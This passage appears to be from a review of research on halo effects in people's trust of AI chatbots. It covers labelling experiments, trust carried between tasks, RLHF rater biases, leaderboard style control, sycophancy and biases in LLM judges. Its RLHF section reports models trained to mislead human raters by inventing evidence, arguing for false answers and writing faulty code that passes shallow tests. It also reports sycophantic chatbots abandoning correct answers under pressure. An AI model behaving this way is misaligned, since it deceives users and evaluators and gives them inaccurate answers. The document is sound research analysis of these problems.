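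For the first two questions, people rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The difference between the two AI sources was not significant. The advice was the same under each label, so fluency can't explain the nurse's higher rating.

The nurse's advantage may be reasonable, because a nursing licence is evidence of training and a nurse can lose it for giving dangerous advice. The advantage would be a mistake only if it exceeded the difference in accuracy between nurses and chatbots on such questions, which the experiment did not measure. The result is evidence against a general halo around AI, at least when the alternative is a qualified human. A comparison with advice from a stranger might have given a different result.

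People also rated the nurse higher than the AI nurse on two broader qualities. On seven-point scales, the difference was 0.78 points for competence and 0.63 for benevolence, which included trustworthiness and lack of bias. As with the army officers' ratings, we can't tell from the scores alone whether a general impression affected both or nurses really are better on both.

The "AI nurse" label did not make people trust the advice more, even though specialised training would be a good reason to trust it. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted ChatGPT because it was familiar, or assumed it was already competent in medicine. People who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was only .18, so scepticism accounted for about 3% of the variation in those ratings.

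The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Half the participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to hospital at once with chest discomfort. The others read advice that contradicted those expectations, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Both kinds were accurate, but people rated the credibility of the expected advice at 3.46 and the unexpected advice at 3.12. The gap was more than twice as large for chest discomfort as for diet.

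If people's knowledge is sound, advice that fits it is more likely to be true, so some preference for such advice is reasonable. Confirmation bias could strengthen that preference. Neither explanation involves a halo effect, because people were comparing the advice with their own beliefs, not with another quality of the source. The preference could protect people from a chatbot's strange mistakes, but it could also make them reject good advice that surprises them.

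Two other experiments also found no advantage for AI. In the larger sunscreen experiment, people rated the credibility of the scientist's information at 5.38 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 4.96, although the content was the same. The gap in trustworthiness was slightly wider, with 5.64 for the scientist and 5.11 for the chatbot. Li and Aral presented the same text as either an AI summary or an ordinary search result. People trusted the ordinary result 0.04 points more, a tiny difference that did not hold up in one of their checks.

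All three experiments measured stated trust, but people may rate a human expert more highly and still follow a chatbot when it is the only help available. The students in the puzzle experiments, for instance, had no nurse or professor to ask. Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who could not correctly name the source of the advice, so their result applies to people who noticed the label, which people may overlook in everyday use.

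Chatbots often carry the name of a company or hospital, with or without an AI label. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of such chatbots, and say the effect of an organisation's branding on trust is poorly understood. An airline's name gives a passenger some reason to trust its chatbot about refunds, since the airline should know its own rules and may have to answer for the chatbot's mistakes. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave misleading information, a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the company responsible. If the passenger trusts the chatbot just as much about the visa she needs, the airline's name may have created a halo.

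## Experiments on trust carried from one task to another

A chatbot's record on one subject can lead people to trust it on another, just as an airline's name can. This is the halo between skills in the example of the student's essay and her drug dose, and it can occur without any influence from the chatbot's tone or branding.

### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 adults in the United States worked with the same simulated AI assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan one-day trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, and each task came first, second and third equally often.

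In every round, participants chose whether to answer for themselves or let the assistant answer for them. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. They also gave an estimate before each task, so the researchers could compare their estimates at the end of one task with those at the start of the next.

The researchers made this comparison with a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other things fixed:

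starting estimate = constant + c × final estimate on the previous task + adjustments for the task, its position and the participant

The value of c would be 0 if people started afresh with each task and 1 if they carried over all of any difference in confidence. The estimate was 0.296, or 0.432 in a simpler version without the adjustment for the participant. Someone who finished a task 10 points more confident in the assistant would therefore start the next one three or four points more confident.

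Biswas and colleagues also ran the analysis two other ways and got much smaller numbers. The intervals below are calculated from their published standard errors.

| What predicts the starting estimate | Change per 10 points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final estimate on the previous task | 4.3 | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| The same, partly adjusted for each participant's general level | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.8 |
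| The same, comparing each participant only with herself | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 |
| The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 |

The first two rows can't show that experience with one task changed expectations of the next, because people who think highly of AI will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of another, whatever the assistant does in between. These differences between people were large, and participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation gave starting estimates 8.4 points higher.

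The third row removes those differences by comparing each participant with her own usual level. It shows whether she began a task more confident than usual after ending the previous one more confident than usual. Hardly any carry-over remained, but this method probably understates it. If she happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate, her estimate at the end of that task will tend to be higher too, while her start on the third task is likely to be nearer her normal level. A high final estimate on the second task then tends to be followed by a lower starting estimate on the third, which hides any carry-over.

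The assistant's actual accuracy is better evidence of cause, because participants did the tasks in random order. A participant who had just seen the assistant get 90% of the picture questions right would start the next task about five points more confident than one who had seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. In the main text, Biswas and colleagues report that accuracy had no significant effect, but that analysis also held people's final estimates fixed. Like the adjustment for trust in the search experiment on warmth, this hides any effect that works by changing those estimates. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy did predict the next starting estimate when they left the final estimates out.

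One weakness of the five-point figure is that the assistant was always worst at grammar and best at pictures, so something else about those tasks could have caused the difference. In the grammar task, for instance, the assistant was right only 30% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing and may have made it look especially foolish. Randomly assigning the three accuracy levels to the three tasks for each participant would have removed this problem.

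The other weakness is that the analysis includes the third task. Everyone who planned trips last had already seen the assistant do both grammar and pictures, and only the order differed. A person who averaged everything she had seen would have the same expectations in either order, so including these cases may make the carry-over look smaller than it is. Comparing people who planned trips second with those who planned them first would be more informative. It would also show whether good performance on pictures raised expectations (a halo effect) or bad performance on grammar lowered them (a horn effect).

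The effect on behaviour was probably modest. When a participant's estimate was 10 points higher, the odds that she let the assistant answer the next question were about 20% higher. At that rate, a five-point difference carried over from the previous task would raise a 50% chance of relying on the assistant to about 52%.

### Slow learning within a task

Participants also changed their minds slowly during each task. Under Bayes' rule, a person's estimate should change after each answer by:

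warranted change = (result − expected chance of a right answer) ÷ (n + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far. n measures how firmly the person held her first opinion, as if it rested on n earlier answers. The researchers estimated n by asking people in advance how much one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate. Someone who starts at 60% and says that a right answer would take her to 64% has an n of 9, because (1 − 0.60) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.04.

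On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as this formula required, so the person in the example would go from 60% to about 62%. Since n came from people's own predictions, they may have been too cautious during the task, or they may have overestimated beforehand how much one answer would sway them.

Slow learning affects how to interpret the carry-over. If people's final opinion of the assistant is still largely the one they brought to the experiment, then some of what seems to pass from the first task to the second was there before either. Slow learning also means that a 60-point gap in accuracy produced a smaller gap in belief. If people's final estimates for grammar and pictures differed by only 20 points, a five-point difference at the start of the next task would mean that they carried over a quarter of the gap, close to the three points in ten from the main analysis.

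Automation researchers also use the terms *system-wide trust* for the low end of Lee and See's functional specificity and *component-specific trust* for the high end. Biswas and colleagues' participants were in between. They carried over only part of their opinion, but expected much the same from the assistant at every task. After adjustment for their previous estimate, their average starting estimates for trips and pictures were within three points of the one for grammar, although the assistant's real accuracy differed by up to 60 points. They had no information about which task it would do worst, so it was reasonable to start with a single expectation.

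### How much carry-over is warranted

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational because they consider the three tasks unrelated. That standard is too strict for someone who doesn't know how good an assistant is. As the earlier Bayesian example showed, an assistant's success at one task should raise that person's expectations for another if assistants that are good at the first also tend to be good at the second.

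Real models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, using 12 tests that ranged from graduate-level science to banking work. The leaderboard had scores on all 12 for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of .79. Tests of paid professional work and tool use correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data on 156 models from the same leaderboard company and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten tests.

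Much of this link exists because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, so it is less helpful to someone choosing between chatbots released in the same month. Zhu cites Kearns's analysis of another leaderboard, where the average correlation fell from .64 to .48 after adjusting for model size. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the share of common variation due to the main factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true reduction could be zero.

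The correlation between tasks falls much further if the user already knows how good the model is overall. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that 45 models' scores on different document tasks correlated .66 on average, but only .09 after adjustment for each model's general ability. After that adjustment, the correlation was .38 for skills of the same kind and .07 for skills of different kinds.

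These correlations can be turned into a rough standard for carry-over:

warranted rise = rise on the first task × correlation × (spread of scores on the second task ÷ spread on the first)

The table assumes that models' scores are equally spread out on both tasks.

| What the user knows about the model | Correlation | Warranted rise per 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .79 | 7.9 |
| Its size | .48 | 4.8 |
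| Its general ability | .09 | 0.9 |

The participants carried over three or four points in ten, which is less than the first two figures and more than the third. The first row seems closest to their situation because they had never used this assistant before, and by that standard they carried over too little. Their estimates for the next task were still wrong, but only because the researchers had scripted an assistant with very uneven skills. The experiment shows that trust can spread from one task to another, which a halo effect requires, but not that participants carried over too much.

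A student who has used a well-known chatbot for years is closer to the last row. She has a good idea of its general quality, so one more well-edited essay should barely affect her trust in the drug doses it gives. If her trust rose by three or four points out of ten, most of the increase would be a halo effect. These figures are a rough guide, because Zhu's 12 tests do not include grammar, trip planning or picture questions, and neither set of results covers drug doses.

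Even if scores on the two tasks were perfectly correlated, a model could be much more accurate on one than the other, because the correlation would mean only that models rank in the same order on both. A chatbot could be the best available at both grammar and medicines, yet get 95% of grammar questions right and 60% of questions about doses. A user who learns that it is excellent at grammar can infer that it is probably better than its rivals on medicines, but not that it is 95% accurate on them, because the questions about doses are harder.

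Links between abilities may also change as models develop. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models' scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. One main factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. This could mean users should now carry less trust from one task to another, although the later group contained only four models, and Zhu's much larger and more recent set still had a dominant general factor.

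In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This is closer to a halo effect than the carry-over in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, because people had information about the agent's separate skills and still didn't fully use it. But slow learning could produce the same result, and people who have seen only a few answers are right to keep some of their original expectations.

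### Generalising from a single answer

Most people judge a chatbot from particular questions, not from ten rounds of one task with a known score. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from one answer. They call the rule that people seem to follow the *human generalization function*, and write it as b(x | x′, f). Here f is a model, x′ is a question whose answer the user has seen, and x is a question she has not yet asked. The function gives her estimate of the chance that the model will answer x correctly. Without the first answer, her estimate is b(x | f), so the effect of seeing it is:

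change in belief = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

For the student, x′ might be a request to correct a paragraph, and x might be a question about a dose. If she thinks the chatbot has a 70% chance of getting the dose right before it corrects the paragraph and a 75% chance afterward, her estimate has risen by five percentage points.

The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, logic puzzles and film recommendations. Each respondent first estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise the estimate. In the first stage, which paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. Later stages included more pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, so the full collection overstates how often people revise their estimates.

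People were selective about which answers they treated as relevant, whereas a general halo from one good answer should have raised their estimates for nearly everything. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when an answer to one question would change people's beliefs about how the model they were judging would do on another. BERT predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not affect people's confidence in that model's arithmetic, but that a wrong answer in chemistry would lower their confidence in its knowledge of metabolism. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81, against 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

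This is good evidence against a strong halo from a single answer, though the method may have made a halo less likely. Respondents saw two questions together and had to consider how they were related, which a student doing her own work might never do. A halo could also build up over weeks of good answers, even if no single answer was enough to change an estimate.

Selective inferences can still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues give examples in which a correct answer made respondents think Llama-2 was more likely to get a second question right, but it got that question wrong. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a simple arithmetic question. It worked out where one player ended up in a puzzle about a football match, but failed a very similar puzzle about another player. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't say which of two short stories described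 something clearly wrong.

Most of these inferences would have been safe if the user had been judging a human. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept, such as defining a metaphor, but fails another that would be easy for a person who understood the concept. A user who expects a chatbot's knowledge to fit together as a person's does is reasonably generalizing from people, but the pattern doesn't hold for chatbots. This mistake is closer to the mistaken beliefs about how skills are related, discussed earlier, than to being swayed by a good impression.

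Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test that supports this explanation. They showed people answers in chemistry and logic without saying whether each came from a human or an LLM. When people became more confident that a human would get the next question right, the human usually was more likely to do so. For LLMs, people's confidence was less clearly related to the results. The human answers came from only 15 people, and the test covered only two of the many subjects people ask chatbots about.

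### When a better model does worse

Mistaken generalisations can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance as its accuracy on the questions people choose to ask:

performance = sum over all questions of h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

The first term, h(x | f), is the share of a user's questions that are x. The second is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model answers more questions correctly, so the second term is 1 more often, but its successes may also lead people to ask questions it can't answer.

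In one example, two models can do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. A user tries the first model, sees its limits and asks it only arithmetic questions. She tries the second, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and asks it all three types of question. If she asks 100 questions of each type, the first model answers all 100 of its questions correctly, while the second answers 200 of its 300 correctly. The second model's accuracy in use is therefore 67% instead of 100%, even though it can answer everything the first can.

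Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The second model has given her 100 more right answers than the first and 100 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful to her. With drug doses, where a wrong answer can do far more harm, she would be better off with the weaker model.

The researchers compared eight models, none newer than early 2024, to see whether this happened in practice. They used BERT's predictions to simulate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and scored each model on how well those beliefs matched its real performance. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. When errors mattered so much that people should use a model only if they were 99% sure of it, the order reversed: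 Alpaca scored 0.392 and GPT-4 scored 0.379.

That reversal was small, and it was found in an earlier generation of models. It could also occur without a halo effect. A stronger model shows people more right answers, which should make a sensible user more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. Newer models that make fewer mistakes give people fewer wrong answers to trust, although people may also ask them harder and riskier questions. Testing newer models would require new judgements from people as well as new answers from the models, because users' expectations have probably changed since the survey.

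### Failures that spread

Bad answers seem to change people's expectations more often than good ones. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict how likely people were to change their estimate for 10,000 random pairs of questions. The average predicted chance was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. As in the earlier Bayesian example, people who expect mostly right answers should change their estimates further after a mistake than after a success, so this difference need not be a horn effect. The predictions also cover only whether estimates would change, so they can't show that people overreacted.

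The difficulty of the failed question matters too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one. This is usually a good rule for judging people, since a person who can't do simple sums probably can't do harder mathematics. It works less well for LLMs with uneven skills. By human standards, someone who had first seen Llama-2 fail the simple arithmetic would have had good reason to reject its correct answer to the economics question. If she kept judging the model this way after learning how uneven its skills were, her distrust would be a horn effect.

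One system's failure can also reduce trust in others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. After one algorithm performed badly, people were less willing to use the other, unrelated algorithms. Richardson and colleagues call this the "one bad apple" effect and attribute it partly to a loss of confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

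Some of that caution could be justified outside the laboratory. Separate algorithms in an experiment can be independent, but different companies' LLMs learn from overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer points out, so a false claim repeated by one may also be repeated by another. If a chatbot gives the student a wrong dose, she should be somewhat more suspicious of a rival chatbot's answer to the same question. She has much less reason to distrust a satellite navigation system, and losing trust in that would be a clearer case of a horn effect.

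Manoli and colleagues found a similar spread in moral judgements. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people who saw one AI behave harmfully in a simulated task came to distrust AI systems in general, and they generalised more strongly than people did from one human to other humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but the difference may be justified. Many products can run on copies of one model, so a harmful tendency in one may be present in all of them, whereas one bank clerk's dishonesty is weak evidence about other clerks. The difference would be a bias only if people extended their distrust to AI systems that had no more in common with the first than two humans have with each other.

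A pleasant experience with one chatbot seems to spread less widely. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, studied 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of chatbots. Those who had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 became less afraid of it and enjoyed it more, but they also became more critical of its abilities. A general halo would have made them think better of those abilities. The conversation reduced their fear of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract ones, and had no effect on their hopes for what AI could do for society.

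These results don't establish that bad impressions of AI spread further than good ones. Schmidt and colleagues measured feelings after a short chat, while Richardson and colleagues measured willingness to use algorithms after one had failed. A fair comparison would require showing people equally surprising successes and failures by the same system, then asking them to estimate another system's accuracy.

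## Rating studies with human judges and with models as judges

In most of the experiments so far, people judged a finished chatbot. Companies also have people rate a chatbot's answers during development, and use the ratings to train it and to compare it with rivals. If raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, training on their ratings can make a chatbot sound more confident without making it more accurate.

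### How ratings shape a model

Most developers use a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters first see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. The usual formula is:

log-odds that raters prefer answer A to answer B = score of A − score of B

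Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2 and the log-odds are 0.405, so the reward model should score A 0.405 points higher than B. In the last step, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the chatbot's original behaviour.

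Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose a confident answer over an equally accurate cautious one 60% of the time. With the penalty, the chatbot gets the best result by changing its odds of writing a confident answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ strength of penalty)

If the chatbot was initially equally likely to write either answer and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1 in favor of the confident answer. About 98% of its answers will be confident, although raters preferred confidence only 60% of the time. Training may stop before this point, but it still makes confident answers more likely.

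Some raters in this example may have chosen the confident answer because they enjoy its style, which is not a halo effect. Others may have chosen it because they think it is more likely to be true. Only the second group has misjudged accuracy, but the reward model learns the same thing from both because it receives only their choices.

### Errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided early evidence that tone affects judgements of accuracy. Crowdworkers looked for errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models of the time. Hidden instructions made some texts assertive and others cautious. To estimate the real error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

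The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts. Cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Because a confident tone was a poor guide to accuracy in this experiment, the crowdworkers' judgments were more likely a halo effect than a reasonable inference from tone. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had checked the texts without knowing which tone they had asked for, and if the assertive and cautious texts had contained the same facts.

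Crowdworkers did not treat every impressive feature as a sign of accuracy. Their estimates of accuracy hardly varied with the complexity of the language, even though texts in complex language contained fewer factual errors than others.

Hosking and colleagues also found what looks like a horn effect. To check that raters were paying attention, they sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and internal contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the raters' other judgements. Some raters may instead have misunderstood the criteria. A true description of a kettle could seem factually wrong to someone expecting a description of a toaster, although the instructions told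 raters to judge the facts regardless of the request.

A separate group of crowdworkers gave each text a single score for overall quality. Refusals lowered this score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on these scores would therefore learn to penalize refusals more than factual errors.

More assertive texts also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of .68. This could mean that assertiveness swayed raters, that better texts sounded more assertive, or both. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model at the same rated quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

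Raters have other biases that can look like a halo in the data. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how researchers use human feedback, warns that people who see a text on its own may not think of better alternatives, and so rate it too highly. It classifies this as anchoring or confirmation bias. Showing raters two answers side by side should help, but it doesn't stop them from choosing the more assertive one.

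### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder to spot. They trained one small model to write computer programs and another to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained the second model separately with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask questions and compare two models' answers.

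For the programs, the researchers rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests out of an average of 34. They chose this reward because the students who would judge the programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. People then judged the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

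The models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved of their work more often.

| Basis of the reward | Change in share of work approved | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 18.3 points higher after training |

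In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

A halo effect should make right answers more believable as well as wrong ones, and these figures show whether it did. Approved work consists of right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted. Wrong judgements consist of right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the wrong answers:

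approved work − wrong judgements = right answers accepted − right answers rejected

For the programs, approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong judgements by 14.4, so people accepted about as many correct programs as before, and almost all the extra approvals went to faulty ones. For the model trained on judgements of arguments, wrong judgements rose by 9.6 points more than approvals did. Since the number of right answers barely changed, people must have wrongly rejected about five more answers in every 100. They had become more willing to agree and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

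The judges' comments suggest how this happened. The trained question-answering model selected favourable evidence or invented it, and argued consistently for false conclusions. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of running. Someone who approves a program because it passed several tests is relying on relevant evidence, not showing a halo effect. The experiment therefore shows that training can exploit whatever raters fail to check, whether or not a halo effect is the reason they fail to check it. The models were small and the time limits were tight, so the effect may differ in size for a modern chatbot and an expert who takes more time.

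### Adjusting leaderboards for style

Public leaderboards rank models by people's preferences, so a company can climb them by giving its model a style that voters like. Some leaderboards try to remove this advantage by estimating the effect of style separately:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + weight × difference in style

The leaderboard calculates the strengths and the weight together from all its votes, then ranks the models by strength alone. Chatbot Arena introduced an adjustment of this type in 2024, called *style control*, which accounts for an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold text.

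Suppose two models are equally strong, but A's answers are twice as long as B's, and doubling the length adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. A will win about 55% of the votes and rank above B on a leaderboard that doesn't adjust for length. With the adjustment, the two will be level.

The adjustment can remove too much. A longer answer may contain a useful warning that the shorter one left out, and voters can reasonably prefer it for that reason. Critics raised the same objection to subtracting a rater's overall opinion from separate scores.

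The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only features that a computer can easily count, such as headings, and misses unwarranted confidence and invented evidence. It also changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains a reward model on the original votes will still teach it to favour length.

### Approval and accuracy

Raters may also reward agreement. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, the "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

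All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge. But when a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

The researchers then had 200 people talk with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary one averaged 4.41 and 4.26. People also found the objective version less respectful than any of the others. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

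A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the version that best resisted pressure. They would also have little reason to prefer the ordinary version to the strongly sycophantic one, although the ordinary version was almost seven times as likely to stick to the right answer.

However, participants never saw the errors that made the agreeable versions less accurate, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of opinion. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether people would still prefer those versions if they had seen the errors.

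They also acknowledge that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement. The objective version was supposed to correct people directly and skip unnecessary praise. If its bluntness made people doubt its reasoning, that would be a horn effect. But people may have had good reason to rate it lower. They were discussing questions with no agreed answer, and a chatbot that keeps challenging a reasonable opinion can be unhelpful. Varying tone and agreement separately would distinguish these explanations.

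An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to on the other two. Of the 50 people using the standard version, 47 consulted it every time and gave the answer it supported, compared with 29 of the 50 using the sycophantic version.

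This is reasonable evidence that people can lose trust in a chatbot that flatters them. The behavioural measure may understate the loss. A sycophantic chatbot endorses the answer a person has already given, so someone who consults it and then ignores it still appears to have followed its advice. Of the 16 people who did this on all three questions without learning the correct answers, 15 said its responses were unreliable.

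Carro concludes that sycophancy lowers trust whether or not people can check the answers. The questionnaires support this less clearly. Stated trust fell significantly only among participants who learned the correct answers, so much of the loss may have come from discovering that the chatbot was wrong. The flattery was also deliberately obvious. The experiment excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some because the sycophantic chatbot had failed to be sycophantic. Only one group could lose participants for this reason, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

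The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because both used an ordinary chatbot as a comparison. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, making the chatbot less agreeable lowered approval, and making it more agreeable did not raise it. In Carro's, making it much more agreeable lowered trust. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as people like, as one would expect if developers had trained them on people's preferences. If so, ratings would discourage blatant flattery but preserve the milder kind that people don't notice.

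### Halo effects in models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers often use *LLM judges*, language models that score the work of other models or of people. Naveed and Fain used one to score emails that people had written with help from the four chatbots. Its scores for the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between chatbots. An LLM judge may share people's biases, because it has learned from text they wrote and often from their ratings too.

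The standard test for a halo effect in a model resembles the experiments on people. The model rates one quality of something, such as the durability of a machine, on a seven-point scale. In a separate conversation, it rates the same quality after reading a favourable or unfavourable remark about an unrelated quality, such as the machine's appearance.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gave 1,000 such tests to each of 20 models. The models took the role of managers in different industries. The bias score is usually the change in the rating divided by the larger of the two ratings, and it is positive when the rating moves in the same direction as the remark. If a favourable remark raised a rating from 4 to 6, the score would be 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

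The average score for the halo effect was 0.34, the sixth highest of the 30 biases tested. Choosing answers at random gave a score close to zero.

| Model | Halo score |
|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.14 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests, so its low score is not a sign of good judgement. Among the larger models, scores did not fall as size increased. Three versions of Llama with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) all scored 0.39, and the version with 405 billion scored 0.40.

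These scores don't show how large the models' error is. An attractive machine may well come from a careful manufacturer, so part of each score could reflect a reasonable inference from one quality to the other. True halo causes the same difficulty in human ratings. Malberg and colleagues meant the two qualities to be independent, but GPT-4o wrote the details of the scenarios, and the researchers checked only ten tests for each bias by hand. The formula also scores a fall from 4 to 2 as 0.50 but an equal rise from 4 to 6 as 0.33, so the average can't show whether models are more prone to halo or horn effects. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

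In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured biases in three models and tried to reduce them. They did not report a separate result for the halo effect, but they tested several related biases, including anchoring. The order of the answers changed the model's choice in 30% to 66% of cases, which matters for any LLM judge that compares two answers.

Adding a warning about bias to the models' instructions greatly reduced their tendency to choose the first option in a list, but made biases such as anchoring slightly worse. The researchers then tried *activation steering*. They recorded a model's internal activity under instructions that encouraged a bias and under instructions that discouraged it, then used the difference to adjust the activity while the model was answering. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. One of the two steered models kept nearly all its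 ability on other tasks, but the other lost up to 19 points when steered away from biases such as anchoring.

These results give some hope that developers could reduce a halo effect in the same way, but someone would have to test it. Steering also requires access to a model's internal activity, which most users of commercial models don't have.

LLM judges can also defer to other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that models checking code for security flaws accepted a tool's false assurances more readily than its false alarms. This resembles automation bias, not a halo effect. Instructions did not reliably help, but verifying each claim separately made one model 12 points more accurate when the assurances were false. When a different person marked each trait of an essay, the halo between the scores weakened. Having a model score each quality of an answer in a separate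 conversation might do the same, unless the same fluent prose influenced every score.

### Human and AI authors

Most studies test either people or models, which makes it hard to compare their biases. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) gave both the same task. It used 30 passages from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote a version of each passage. In each trial, a judge saw the two versions and chose the one that better matched a style, such as a sonnet or a dream.

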